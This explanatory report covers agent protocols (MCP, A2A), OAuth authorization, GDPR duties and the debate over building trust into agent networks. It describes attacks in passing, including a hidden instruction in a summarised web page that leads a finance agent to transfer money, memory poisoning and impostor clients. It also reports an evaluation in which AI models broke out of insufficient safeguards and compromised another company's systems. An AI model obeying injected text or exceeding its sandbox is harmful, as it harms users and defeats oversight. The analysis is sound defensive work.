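# Trust and Safety for LLM Agents: How Agent Ecosystems, Protocols and Privacy Rules Interact

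## Background: agents, protocols and data protection duties

An LLM agent is a system built on a large language model that plans and takes actions, through tools or other systems, to reach a goal. A chatbot can tell someone which flights go to Hamburg, while an agent can look up the flights, choose one and pay for it. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, uses a similarly broad definition in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), describing an AI system that "uses language models to meet a goal". Agents are useful to the extent that they can reach outside systems, such as mailboxes, calendars, shops and other agents, which are usually run by different organisations. The agents, the tool servers, the registries that list them, and the platforms and companies behind them form an agent ecosystem.

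An agent protocol is a published set of rules for the messages that agents exchange with tools or with each other. One benefit of a shared protocol is that developers have less software to write. Connecting ten AI applications to twenty tools takes two hundred connectors if every pair needs its own, but only thirty implementations, one for each application and tool, if they all follow the same protocol. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent find another and delegate tasks to it. Both companies have since handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, as Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) recount in *A2ABREAK*, a security analysis of A2A.

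The protocols that let agents exchange messages also determine much about safety and privacy, including whether a server checks who is calling, how much a caller may see, and what anyone can reconstruct afterwards. European lawmakers wrote data protection requirements on the same points years before these protocols existed.

### One work trip, several organisations

Suppose that Ines, who works for an engineering firm in Porto, has a two-day meeting with a customer in Hamburg and asks her firm's assistant to book the trip. To carry out this one-sentence request, the assistant has to use systems that belong to several other companies.

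The assistant starts with Ines's mailbox, because the dates and the address are in an email from the customer. It reaches the mailbox through a tool server, a program that offers functions such as "search messages" to AI applications. MCP defines how the assistant finds out what functions the server has and calls one of them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the three roles involved. The host is the application the user sees, here the assistant. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to the server. The server is the separate program with the tools. It can run on Ines's own laptop, where the host starts it and the two share one zone of trust, or somewhere on the network, where it needs the same protection as any other web service.

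For the hotel, the assistant calls a second tool server, run by a travel company. The company keeps no list of rooms, so its server passes the query on to a booking service. The same program is then a server to the assistant and a client of the booking service. Ines sees none of this. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, warns against picturing MCP as a simple exchange between a user and an application, since the relationships may cross several systems and organisations.

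The airline has its own agent. The assistant hands it a task (one seat, Porto to Hamburg, arriving before noon) and leaves it to work out how to do it. A2A supplies the rules for finding the airline's agent, through a description the agent publishes of itself, and for delegating the task and getting the result back. Lotfi and colleagues point out that remote agents are opaque by design, so the assistant cannot see which tools the airline's agent calls or whether it gives part of the job to another agent. A series of such hand-offs is called a delegation chain.

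| Where the request crosses | Who is on the other side | Protocol | Personal data that may cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to mailbox | Mail provider | MCP | Ines's messages, and the names and words of everyone who wrote to her |
| Assistant to hotel search | Travel company, then a booking service | MCP, then the booking service's own interface | Dates, city, budget, name, phone number |
| Assistant to airline's agent | Airline, and anyone it delegates to | A2A | Name, date of birth, payment details, a request for a kosher meal or a wheelchair |

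### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

At each crossing the other side has two things to check. Authentication establishes who is calling. Authorization settles what that caller may do. The mail provider may be quite certain that a request comes from the assistant of Ines's firm and still have to decide whether the assistant may delete messages. In the current MCP specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the difference shows up in the errors that a server returns. Code 401 means that the caller has sent no valid token, and code 403 that the token is good but does not stretch to this request. (The official label of 401 is, unhelpfully, "Unauthorized".)

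MCP relies for this on OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one application act on an account held elsewhere without handing over the password. A password would let the assistant do everything that Ines can do, until she changed it. OAuth puts an access token in its place: a string of characters that stands for a limited permission. The limit is the scope, a label such as "files:read". Besides the user there are three parties. The client is the software that wants access. The authorization server signs the user in and issues tokens. The resource server holds the data or functions, and in MCP that is the tool server. For Ines's mailbox the exchange runs like this:

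1. The assistant's client sends the mail tool server a request without a token. The server refuses with a 401 and points to a document that names its authorization server. It should also name the scope that the request needs.
2. The client presents an identifier to the authorization server. Obtaining that identifier is client registration, the step in which an application becomes known to the server that issues its tokens.
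3. The client opens the authorization server's page in Ines's browser. She signs in and approves the access.
4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code. The client trades the code for a token, and proves with a one-time secret that it is the program that began the exchange.
5. The client attaches the token to every further request, and the tool server checks each time that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this particular server.

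If the assistant later tries to send a message with a token that only allows reading, the server returns a 403 error, and the client can ask Ines to authorize a wider scope.

The check in step 5 also affects longer chains, because a tool server may not accept a token meant for another server or pass along one it has received. The travel company therefore cannot forward the assistant's token to the booking service and needs separate access there. This prevents a token from being used at other servers, but it also means that Ines's approval at the first server does not automatically carry over to the next. The scopes in the specification's examples, "files:read" and "files:write", name a kind of data and an operation, but not a purpose. A token that lets the assistant read mail to find the date of the Hamburg meeting will usually let it read mail for any other purpose.

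### What MUST, SHOULD and MAY commit a builder to

How many of these checks a server performs depends on capitalised keywords in the A2A specification, which follow the definitions for internet standards in Bradner (1997), *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a builder may have valid reasons to depart from in particular circumstances, but only after understanding and weighing the consequences. MAY, or OPTIONAL, leaves the choice open. Bradner explains that one vendor may include an optional item because it is required in a particular market, while another may leave it out.

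Bradner attached a rule to MAY that systems with an option and systems without it must still be able to work together. This is sensible for a convenience feature, because nobody loses a connection over it, but it removes most of the pressure to adopt a safeguard. For instance, A2A lets the airline sign its agent's self-description, so that others can verify where the description came from, but doesn't require a signature. If the assistant accepts both signed and unsigned descriptions, the signature gives Ines little protection against an impostor. The firm can decide to deal only with agents that sign, but it will then have fewer airlines to choose from.

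Under the MCP specification, an authorization server SHOULD include in its reply an identifier that shows which server is answering. If the identifier is missing and the server never announced that it would send one, the client proceeds anyway. The specification says a later revision is expected to change this SHOULD to a MUST, which suggests that the current rule is a concession to servers that don't yet send the identifier.

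Authorization is optional in MCP, so the MUSTs that govern it may bind fewer builders than they seem to. A builder who offers authorization over the web SHOULD follow the authorization specification. Its MUSTs, including the duty to check that each token was meant for this server, apply only to builders who follow it. A security default is the protection a system has when its builder follows the protocol and adds nothing optional, so MCP provides no authorization by default.

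Builders often leave out safeguards that a protocol makes optional, but not always. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the open internet, of which 40.55% offered their tools without any authentication. The rest authenticated callers even though the protocol did not require it, and most of the unauthenticated servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive behind them. Bradner had already warned that the security effects of skipping a requirement or recommendation "may be very subtle". He asked specification authors to explain those effects, because most builders will not have had the benefit of the discussion behind the text.

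### What the GDPR asks of Ines's firm

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), governs the handling of personal data, and every row of the table above contains some. It assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Ines's firm chose to use an assistant for travel, so the firm is a controller for this booking. A software company that runs the assistant on the firm's instructions is probably a processor. The airline sells seats for its own purposes and is most likely a separate controller, while the travel company could be either, depending on what it does with the queries. The agent has no legal role of its own. The AEPD treats agents as a means by which organisations process data, and addresses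 its guidance to the controllers and processors who use them.

Purpose limitation requires an organisation to state its purpose before it collects personal data, and forbids it from using the data for an incompatible purpose. Mining Ines's mail to see which employees might be looking for another job would be a very different purpose from reading it to find the meeting.

Under the rule of data minimisation, the firm may process only the personal data that it needs for the purpose. The assistant has access to thousands of emails but needs only one. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, applies the rule to detail as well as volume in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). Under these guidelines, the controller should not collect precise data where less precise data is enough.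 The hotel search needs a city and two dates, but not the customer's name. The airline may need to know about the wheelchair or the kosher meal, but these details can reveal health or religion, which the GDPR protects more strictly as special category data.

The duty of security requires protection against unauthorised or unlawful use as well as accidental loss. The EDPB wants controllers to limit who can access which data, to maintain those limits throughout the data flow, and to use audit trails as a routine control. A controller can do this fairly easily on its own servers, but in a delegation chain it depends on what the other parties check and record.

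Ines's click in the OAuth exchange gives a program access to an account, but it doesn't fulfill any of these duties. The GDPR protects the customer in Hamburg as much as it protects her, and the assistant reads his email even though he never clicked on anything.

### Article 25 and the authors of protocols

Article 25(1) of the regulation, on data protection by design, requires the controller to build these principles into its processing through appropriate technical and organisational measures, both when it decides on the means and during the processing itself. The controller must choose measures that take into account the state of the art, the cost, the circumstances of the processing and the risks to people. Article 25(2) requires the controller to ensure that, by default, its systems process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This applies to how much data the controller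 collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can access them.

The law lets a controller choose its measures, but under the EDPB's test they must work for the processing in question, and the controller must be able to show that they do. A firm therefore cannot defend itself solely on the ground that its server follows the MCP specification, and it does not automatically break the law by omitting something that the specification leaves optional. Recognised standards can help indicate the state of the art, but the controller must still verify that they suit its own case. The EDPB also counts protocols among the "means for processing" that a controller settles at the design stage, so a firm must be able to justify its decision to connect its assistant through a given protocol.

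Article 25 of the GDPR binds controllers, not protocol authors. Both paragraphs that impose duties state what "the controller shall" do, and the EDPB acknowledges that even producers of software and services are "not directly addressed". A recital in the regulation's explanatory preamble adds only that producers should be encouraged to bear data protection in mind. Protocol authors are further removed than producers, since they publish a text that other people turn into products. Anthropic and Google have Article 25 duties where they act as controllers for services they run, but those duties do not extend to the wording of MCP or A2A.

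This arrangement has some merit. Protocol designers cannot know whether a server will hold weather forecasts or medical records, and requiring a login for the forecasts would be a nuisance that protects nobody's privacy. The controller does know, but has limited means of acting on that knowledge. The EDPB tells controllers who use third-party software to switch off functions that have no legal basis or do not fit the purpose, and not to choose producers whose systems fail to support compliance, because the controllers will be held accountable. Switching off unwanted functions does not supply missing ones. If the messages between two agents do not carry the purpose for which one of them passed on Ines's data, her firm can add a note of its own, but the note achieves nothing unless the airline's agent reads and respects it. A controller can credibly threaten to leave one software vendor among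 several, but the threat is much weaker against a protocol, which is valuable precisely because everybody else uses it. The text of Article 25 cannot settle whether controllers can in practice make up for what a protocol leaves optional or does not carry at all.

Germany's data protection authorities, who act together as the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), want to shift part of the burden of data protection to manufacturers and providers. *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), a December resolution, argues that the principles in Article 25 of the GDPR are in substance meant for manufacturers, importers and providers, yet bind only those who use the hardware and software. Small firms with no influence over a product's design are therefore solely liable for it. The DSK had proposed duties for manufacturers as early as 2019, and now cites as models the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, two later EU laws that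 apply earlier in the development chain. Its more detailed *Stellungnahme zum Digital Fitness Check* (2026) proposes that all the data protection principles apply to manufacturers and providers, that these companies supply standardised information for their customers' risk assessments, and that the duty to set protective defaults extend to processors.

Meike Kamp, who chaired the DSK at the time, complained that the European Commission's own plan for reforming the GDPR had passed over simple changes of this sort. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), so the regulation may still change. The German proposal concerns makers and providers of IT products, and it is unclear whether it would apply to a foundation that publishes a specification and sells nothing.

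## The argument for building trust into agent networks from the start

Ines's firm cannot easily make up for safeguards missing from a protocol, and some researchers argue that designers must build these safeguards into agent networks from the start. Engineers at several companies that run web and identity systems think the standards that already protect other software will mostly be enough, with extra layers where they fall short. The dispute is fairly new because earlier research on trustworthy AI mostly examined one model at a time.

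### From one model to many agents

*A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, March 2025) extended that research to agents. It divides an agent's trustworthiness into an intrinsic part (the language model, its memory and its tools) and an extrinsic part (its users, other agents and its surroundings). For each component, the survey collects known attacks, defences and tests, and it covers privacy, fairness, truthfulness and robustness as well as safety.

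Every added component brings its own weaknesses. If someone plants false information in an agent's long-term memory, it can keep influencing the agent until somebody finds and removes it. Other agents are also a risk. The survey describes experiments in which a manipulated image compromised one agent and then spread exponentially through a group. Yu and colleagues also criticise most tests for using fixed sets of questions, although an agent's behaviour depends on what it encounters as it works.

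*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, June 2025) reviews work on systems of several cooperating agents. It adapts trust, risk and security management (TRiSM), an existing framework for governing AI, to these systems under the headings of explainability, governance over the system's life, application security and privacy. It also separates trust, a user's willingness to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves it. In one example, purchasing and logistics agents in a supply chain leak sensitive data while coordinating, possibly in breach of the GDPR. The review proposes two new metrics, for how well agents collaborate and how well they use tools, but it is a conceptual survey and runs no experiments with them. It therefore shows which failures researchers worry about but doesn't measure how often they happen.

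Ines's trip involves a further complication, because no single company runs all the agents. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, a survey from December, distinguish closed groups of agents under one operator from open ecosystems, where agents from different developers find and use each other. They argue that an open ecosystem needs four pillars:

- **Standardised protocols**, so that agents can talk to tools and to each other.
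- **Registration and discovery**, so that the assistant can find an airline's agent with the right skills.
- **Vetting of resources**, which means checking every tool, agent or data source before using it.
- **Governance**, meaning shared means of monitoring agents and establishing who was responsible, in a setting that nobody controls as a whole.

MCP and A2A mainly supply protocols. Vetting and governance also need somebody to do checks and settle disputes, which a message format cannot provide. Wibowo and Polyzos conclude that safety is "not an add-on" and that developers must design it together with an agent's capabilities. They base this conclusion on examining the components one by one, and do not compare networks built with safety from the start to networks that added it later.

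### Why well-behaved agents may not be enough

In their vision paper *Trustworthy Agent Network*, Yao, Yao and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for trust that is "baked in, not bolted on", a phrase from the subtitle. They claim that retrofitting protocols designed largely for individual agents cannot fully guarantee that an agent network is trustworthy.

Developers usually try to make an agent safe through alignment, which means training its model to behave as they intend. According to Yao and colleagues, a network of aligned agents can still fail in ways that would not show up in any single agent.

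In adversarial composition, a harmful input passes through a harmless agent and takes effect in a more powerful one. In the paper's example, a finance agent asks another agent to summarise a web page, and the summary contains a hidden instruction to transfer money. The finance agent checks only that it has received text, so it makes the transfer. The network had no guarantee that outside text could not act as an instruction.

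Semantic misalignment can occur without an attacker. One agent might ask for "the best route", meaning one that avoids danger, while another takes "best" to mean shortest and sends the traveller through a conflict zone. Ines's assistant could have a milder version of this problem if it asked the airline's agent for the best flight and got the cheapest, which included a night at an airport.

Cascading failure starts with a small error that later agents accept and build on. Agents can also get stuck in an endless loop. In the paper's hypothetical example, a coding agent keeps making cosmetic changes to a faulty program and a testing agent keeps rejecting it, while the computing bill grows.

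The paper also describes a privacy failure that, like the previous one, arises from combination. One agent contributes anonymised medical records and another contributes public voter registrations with names and birth dates. Each step passes its own check, but the two data sets together may identify patients. In a delegation chain, the two sources could easily belong to different controllers, neither of whom can see the other's data.

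### What "baked in" means

Yao and colleagues define the two designs by modeling a network as a system that moves from state to state. A state *s* describes everything about the network at one moment, and an action *a* is a message or a tool call. A transition function δ gives the next state, δ(*s*, *a*). Some of the possible states form a safe set.

With bolted-on trust, δ can lead to any state, and a separate monitor checks the result. The network moves to δ(*s*, *a*) if the monitor approves and otherwise stays at *s*, so safety depends on the monitor catching every unsafe result. With baked-in trust, δ(*s*, *a*) is in the safe set for every safe state *s* and every action *a*, so no sequence of actions can take the network from a safe state to an unsafe one.

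The paper illustrates this with a user who searches for a person by US social security number. A bolted-on system looks up the record and relies on a filter to catch sensitive details. In a baked-in system, the search has no field for social security numbers. Similarly, Ines's firm could give the assistant access to all her mail and monitor what it reads, or give it a tool that returns only the date and place of a named meeting.

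From this definition the paper derives four design principles, with suggestions for putting them into practice.

| Principle | What must hold | Suggested means |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional robustness | Whatever an untrusted agent outputs, the network stays safe | Restricted sets of actions, formally checked workflows |
| Semantic containment | An action that is consistent with a request produces a result the sender intended | Requests that state their intent and limits in a fixed format |
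| Accountability | Any unsafe state leads back to the agents that contributed to it | A record of origins attached to each state |
| Cross-boundary reliability | Every task ends within a fixed budget, in success or in a safe failure | Resource limits, detection of deadlocks |

Yao and colleagues then rate existing techniques against the principles. In their view, MCP and A2A messaging each partly satisfy three principles but do not satisfy semantic containment at all. No technique on their list fully achieves it. The ratings are their own judgments and are not backed by experiments.

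### Where the argument is strong and where it is thin

The distinction between baked-in and bolted-on trust is less sharp than the slogan. If the monitor never makes a mistake, it and the original δ together form a new transition function that never leaves the safe set, which is the definition of baked-in trust. The distinction therefore depends on whether the check can fail, not on when someone added it. A strict permission check added to a ten-year-old system is baked in by this definition, while a language model that screens messages is bolted on even if it came with the first release.

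Timing matters for actions that cannot be undone. Rolling back to an earlier state can restore a draft document, but it cannot reverse a payment that has already reached the airline. Timing also matters for shared standards, because every later change needs the cooperation of people who have already built on them. For example, MCP still recommends but does not require a server identifier. These are good practical reasons to start early, but they don't show that retrofitting cannot work.

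Defining which states are safe is a harder problem. A designer can write a rule that no payment may exceed 500 euros without approval, but it is much more difficult to write one that permits every flight that suits Ines and no others. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that agents' possible actions are implicit in natural language, and that rigid limits would make agents less useful. Their condition for semantic containment assumes a test of whether an action is consistent with a request, but they leave inventing that test to future work. If a language model did the testing, its results would vary, and the safeguard would count as bolted on under the paper's own standard.

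The evidence for the three failures is uneven, and it is strongest for adversarial composition. Yao and colleagues cite a 2023 study of hidden instructions in real applications, and the experiments in Yu and colleagues' survey show an attack spreading between agents. For cascading failure, Yao and colleagues cite *Generative Agents*, a study of simulated human behaviour, which is very different from a broken supply chain. The conflict zone and the endless coding loop are invented examples. They are plausible and prove that safe parts can, in principle, form an unsafe whole, but a firm can't use them to work out how much to spend on preventing it.

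The comparison of delay and resource use is also hypothetical. Monitoring added afterward is given a delay of more than 100% and two to three times the resource use, while a protocol with trust built in has a delay of about zero. Yao and colleagues present these as the kind of figures to expect and report no measurements. Elsewhere, they warn that checking intent could slow a network down and that strong cryptographic records can require a lot of computation.

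Such records could also conflict with privacy law. A history of which agents handled Ines's request would help her firm find out where her data went. But if it also contained the request for a wheelchair, every party that received the history would see that too. A designer would have to decide what the record leaves out, how long it lasts and who may read it. The paper's accountability principle does not cover these decisions.

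### The case for existing standards and added layers

Yao and colleagues answer four objections in their paper, without naming anyone who holds them. They argue that better-aligned agents would not suffice, because a reviewer can approve code that is correct in itself but dangerous in a particular setting. They reject trust scores because an agent could earn a good score on small jobs and exploit it on a large one. Voting among agents is also inadequate, they argue, since agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. They deny that cryptography already solves the problem, because it "secures the pipe, not the payload's intent".

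In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose that agents use existing standards, including OAuth, and they define no new protocol. They treat an agent as a workload, a running program that needs an identity and credentials like any other. They argue that developers who start afresh often reinvent existing mechanisms and end up with systems that don't work together. The six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. The July 2026 version is an Internet-Draft, a working document without the status of a standard.

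Under one of the draft's rules, the language model MUST NOT have access to the agent's credentials, which stay with the surrounding software. No message from an attacker can make the model reveal a password or token that it never had. This is a baked-in safeguard in Yao and colleagues' sense, and it can be built with existing tools, without a new kind of network.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues does not provide semantic containment, though. It calls the task that a user gives an agent a "mission", and treats translating missions into permissions as out of scope. A permission to read Ines's mail would therefore still cover far more than the search for the Hamburg meeting. Yao and colleagues identify this gap but don't close it.

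Google took a similar approach with A2A. Its *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* treats remote agents as ordinary web applications, so companies can use the security, monitoring and identity systems they already have. It leaves authorization to whoever builds the agent, and advises builders not to send or request sensitive data unless necessary. In *Safeguarding AI Agents*, the security company Palo Alto Networks calls the protocol secure by design and compares it to HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, where security also depends heavily on how people build and run the software at each end.

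Wibowo and Polyzos point out that the original internet had no built-in security or privacy, and they want agent networks to avoid repeating the mistake. The web's history also supports the other side, since HTTPS was added later and people now bank and shop over it every day. HTTPS protects a connection to a known site, but it cannot verify that the site has interpreted the customer's request correctly.

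Contracts and institutions could fill some of the gap. Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, points to the London Clearing House, through which rival banks settled their accounts. It says this worked because each member had a registered identity and a reputation that followed it, and knew what would get it expelled. Salesforce does not think agents have anything comparable yet, so it supports the idea of rules between organisations more than the claim that present arrangements are enough. The comparison is also limited because a bank soon notices a missing payment, while Ines's firm may never learn that an airline's contractor kept her request for a kosher meal. A contract can forbid this, but the firm needs records from the other side to enforce it.

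Designers can combine several bases for trust. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares protocols that draw on claims, proofs, reputation, financial stakes and constraints, among others. A network could put hard constraints on payments and data access, where the rules are clear, and use monitoring and contracts for the rest. Researchers would have to run the same tasks on both designs to find out whether this works better than monitoring alone. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) recommends testing entire delegated workflows, from agent registration to final settlement, and reporting several dimensions of trust separately instead of as one score. These steps would show where a failure begins and how far it spreads.

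### What developers disclose about their agents

Customers cannot run experiments of that kind on every product, so they depend heavily on what developers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much developers publish about 30 widely used, general-purpose agents that were available to the public by 31 December 2025. The researchers selected these from 95 candidates they found with AI-assisted searches. The 30 include chat applications such as ChatGPT Agent, browser agents such as Perplexity Comet, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

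Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, from public documents, websites and demonstrations. At least one other researcher reviewed each entry. The researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across all the agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%). Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, and the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one.

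| What the Index looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| No documented default for telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to its underlying model | 4 |

The last row matters most for the argument about networks, because a test of the model alone leaves out the tools, memory and permissions through which an agent does harm. The four agents are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One case study in the paper counts only two such reports, but the paper's main findings and the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page both list four.) According to the *Further Details* page, only these four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy disclosed safety evaluations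 of the agent.

The Index measures disclosure rather than safety. A company may test its agent thoroughly without publishing the results, and the researchers could have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. They also chose prominent products, so the figures may not apply to smaller developers. Still, a controller that must justify its choice of agent under the GDPR can't rely on tests it has never seen.

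Safety information is scarcest for the agents most likely to deal with other companies' agents. Twenty of the 30 agents supported MCP, and six, all business platforms, supported A2A. For business platforms, 66% of the safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat applications. These platforms tend to present safety as compliance and data security, but customers can learn little from a security certificate about whether an agent will misread a request. HubSpot, for example, lists certifications and a penetration test for its Breeze agents, but publishes neither the test's method nor its results.

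Staufer and colleagues trace part of the problem to the division of labour. One company supplies the model, another the platform, and a business customer configures the agent and connects it to tools. The platform cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Nobody is clearly responsible for evaluating the combined system, where Yao and colleagues expect the failures to arise.

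In June 2026, the AI Agent Index home page still had the 2025 edition. The first edition used data from August 2024 to January 2025, but the researchers changed the selection criteria and most of the fields for the second, so comparing the two would not reliably show whether disclosure has improved. The number of agents has also grown far beyond what a hand-made index can cover. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026.

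Matias and Zhang want independent reporting of incidents, so that the public does not depend on developers' own accounts. They cite a security evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems because the safeguards around the test were insufficient. Other developers then looked for similar incidents and found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The episode is also relevant to the case for baked-in trust, because Yao and colleagues count sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run untrusted software, among the strongest structural constraints available. A sandbox makes an unsafe state unreachable only if its builders have closed every way out.

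## How MCP's authorization rules changed, 2024 to 2026

MCP is a practical test of the claim that designers must build trust in from the start, because its designers did not. The first version, released in November 2024, required no authentication. The maintainers have since added access rules in four revisions, while developers were already building on the protocol. By July 2026, the official software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The revisions have fixed several weaknesses, some of them quite well, but authorization is still optional.

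### Hosts, clients and servers

Ines's assistant, the host in MCP's terms, runs a separate client for each tool server, so it has one client for her mailbox and another for the travel company. The two servers have no connection to each other. If a hotel search contains something from an email, the host put it there, usually because the language model included it in the search request.

A local server runs on the same computer as the host and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. This is MCP's stdio transport. A stdio server SHOULD NOT follow the OAuth rules, and instead takes any credentials it needs from its environment, meaning settings on the machine. The host reaches a remote server over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and anyone who knows the server's address can send it a request.

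MCP's designers originally had in mind a single AI application, such as Claude Desktop, connecting to a local process, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now houses the protocol. This helps explain the missing login, since the person who installed the server was also its user and the operating system already kept other people out. Neither was true once companies put servers on the internet.

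### Five versions in twenty months

Each version of MCP has its date as its name. The fifth, 2026-07-28, is the current one.

| Version | Problem | Main change to access rules | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Every application needed its own connectors | None: no authentication requirement | Nobody, unless a builder chooses to |
| March 2025 | Users had no common way to give a remote server limited access | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE | Clients and authorization servers |
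| June 2025 | A token for one server might also work at another | Each token is for one named server | Clients name the server, and servers check |
| November 2025 | Clients kept meeting authorization servers that did not know them | Client metadata documents become the preferred introduction | Client developers publish them, and authorization servers fetch and check them |
| July 2026 | A client could mistake one authorization server for another | Issuer validation, credentials tied to their issuer, dynamic registration deprecated | Mainly clients; authorization servers should identify themselves |

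MCP's rules adopted OAuth 2.1 in March 2025. It is a consolidated edition of OAuth and is still formally a draft. The one-time secret in Ines's login is part of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The client creates a secret and sends only a scrambled version when it opens the browser page. To exchange the temporary code for a token, the client later sends the original secret, and the authorization server checks that it matches the scrambled version. Somebody who intercepts the code cannot use it without the secret. Under the November 2025 text, the client MUST refuse to continue if the authorization server does not announce support for PKCE.

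The June 2025 revision limited where a token can be used. If Ines approves access for the travel company's server, and a second server trusts the same authorization server, the travel company might be able to use her token there too unless something checks for this. *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, an analysis by the network security company Tigera, dates the fix to this revision. The client must include the tool server's address when it requests approval and again when it requests the token, and the tool server must reject tokens meant for other servers. The client must send the address even if the authorization server ignores it, so the protection is complete only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability", according to the November 2025 text from the Model Context Protocol.

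*Security Best Practices* (Model Context Protocol, 2025), which covers the same version, explicitly forbids servers to forward a caller's token, a practice known as token passthrough, partly because it can make records unreliable. If the travel company forwarded the token to the booking service, the booking service's logs might attribute the request to the wrong party, and the travel company might not know which client had called. An investigator with both sets of records would then be unable to tell who had looked up Ines's trip.

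### How a client introduces itself

The developer of an ordinary web application can register in advance with the few login services it uses, but an MCP client may need to use a new authorization server whenever a user adds a tool. Early versions of the protocol therefore relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client sends its details to a registration address and automatically receives an identifier.

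That was convenient, but authorization servers had to accept and store registrations from clients they didn't know. Parecki (2025), a co-author of the OAuth 2.1 draft, calls this a massive barrier to large companies adopting MCP. Clients also had no standard way to check whether a registration was still valid, so some registered again at every login and the records accumulated. Parecki had seen the same thing happen for years at Mastodon, the social network. He also co-wrote the replacement, so he is not neutral, but anyone can verify the design fault he describes.

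The replacement, the Client ID Metadata Document, is a small file that the client's developer publishes at a web address. It works in four steps:

1. The file gives the client's name, its identifier and the return addresses to which an authorization server may send codes. The identifier is the web address of the file itself.
2. The client presents that address to an authorization server it has never dealt with.
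3. The authorization server fetches the file. It checks that the identifier matches the address exactly and that the return address in the request is on the list.
4. It shows the user the client's name and asks for approval.

With metadata documents, the authorization server doesn't have to store a registration. It relies on the developer's control of a web domain, and can be restricted to an approved list of domains. The project's proposal for November 2025 made these documents a SHOULD and lowered dynamic registration to a MAY. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a client that supports every method should try, in order, an identifier arranged with the server beforehand, a metadata document, and dynamic registration. It should ask the user to type in the details only if all of these fail.

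Metadata documents offer less protection against impostors when a program runs on a laptop, because the return address is on the user's own machine. The document shows what the domain's owner has published, but it can't prove that the program using it is genuine, so an impostor could appear to Ines under her assistant's real name. Authorization servers therefore MUST show her where the authorization code will go and SHOULD add a warning if it will go only to her own computer. I doubt many travellers would understand the warning.

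### Knowing which server answered

The July 2026 version addresses the same many-server problem from the client's side. A client that uses many authorization servers must identify which one replied before it sends an authorization code. It must now record the expected server's identifier before opening the browser, then compare it character for character with the identifier in the reply. The client rejects the reply if the identifiers differ, or if the server had announced an identifier but sent none.

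Clients must also store credentials according to the authorization server that issued them, and MUST NOT use them with another. If a tool server changes its authorization server, the client registers again. Clients that use metadata documents are exempt from this rule, because their identifier is a public web address that any authorization server can look up.

The issuer check is weaker than the PKCE check because a client may still proceed when a server neither announces support for the issuer identifier nor sends one. As long as that exception lasts, the check won't protect clients of servers that have not yet adopted the identifier.

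Most of these duties fall on the people who write clients and authorization servers. Ines's firm probably writes neither, but it can ask its supplier which version of MCP the assistant follows and whether the mail and travel servers are up to date.

### Is OAuth mandatory?

Papers on MCP sometimes call OAuth mandatory, which seems to contradict the optional status of authorization. The June 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already makes authorization OPTIONAL and uses SHOULD for servers on the web. The November 2025 and July 2026 versions keep that wording, but they also require authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1.

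The two claims are about different groups of builders. OAuth 2.1 is mandatory only for those who offer authorization the way MCP specifies. A builder who offers no authorization breaks no rule in the authorization text, and one who checks a pasted key over HTTP departs only from a recommendation (a SHOULD).

In a different part of the specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers, without any such condition, to implement "proper access controls", check the input to their tools and limit how often callers use them. A server that opened Ines's mailbox to the whole internet would comply with the authorization text but, on any sensible reading, violate this rule. The page does not define "proper", however, and a weather forecast may need no access control. MCP therefore requires suitable access control, recommends OAuth for servers on the web, and leaves each builder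 to decide what is suitable. The maintainers report that authorization takes up most of the time developers spend on integration, which gives builders an incentive to decide that they need very little.

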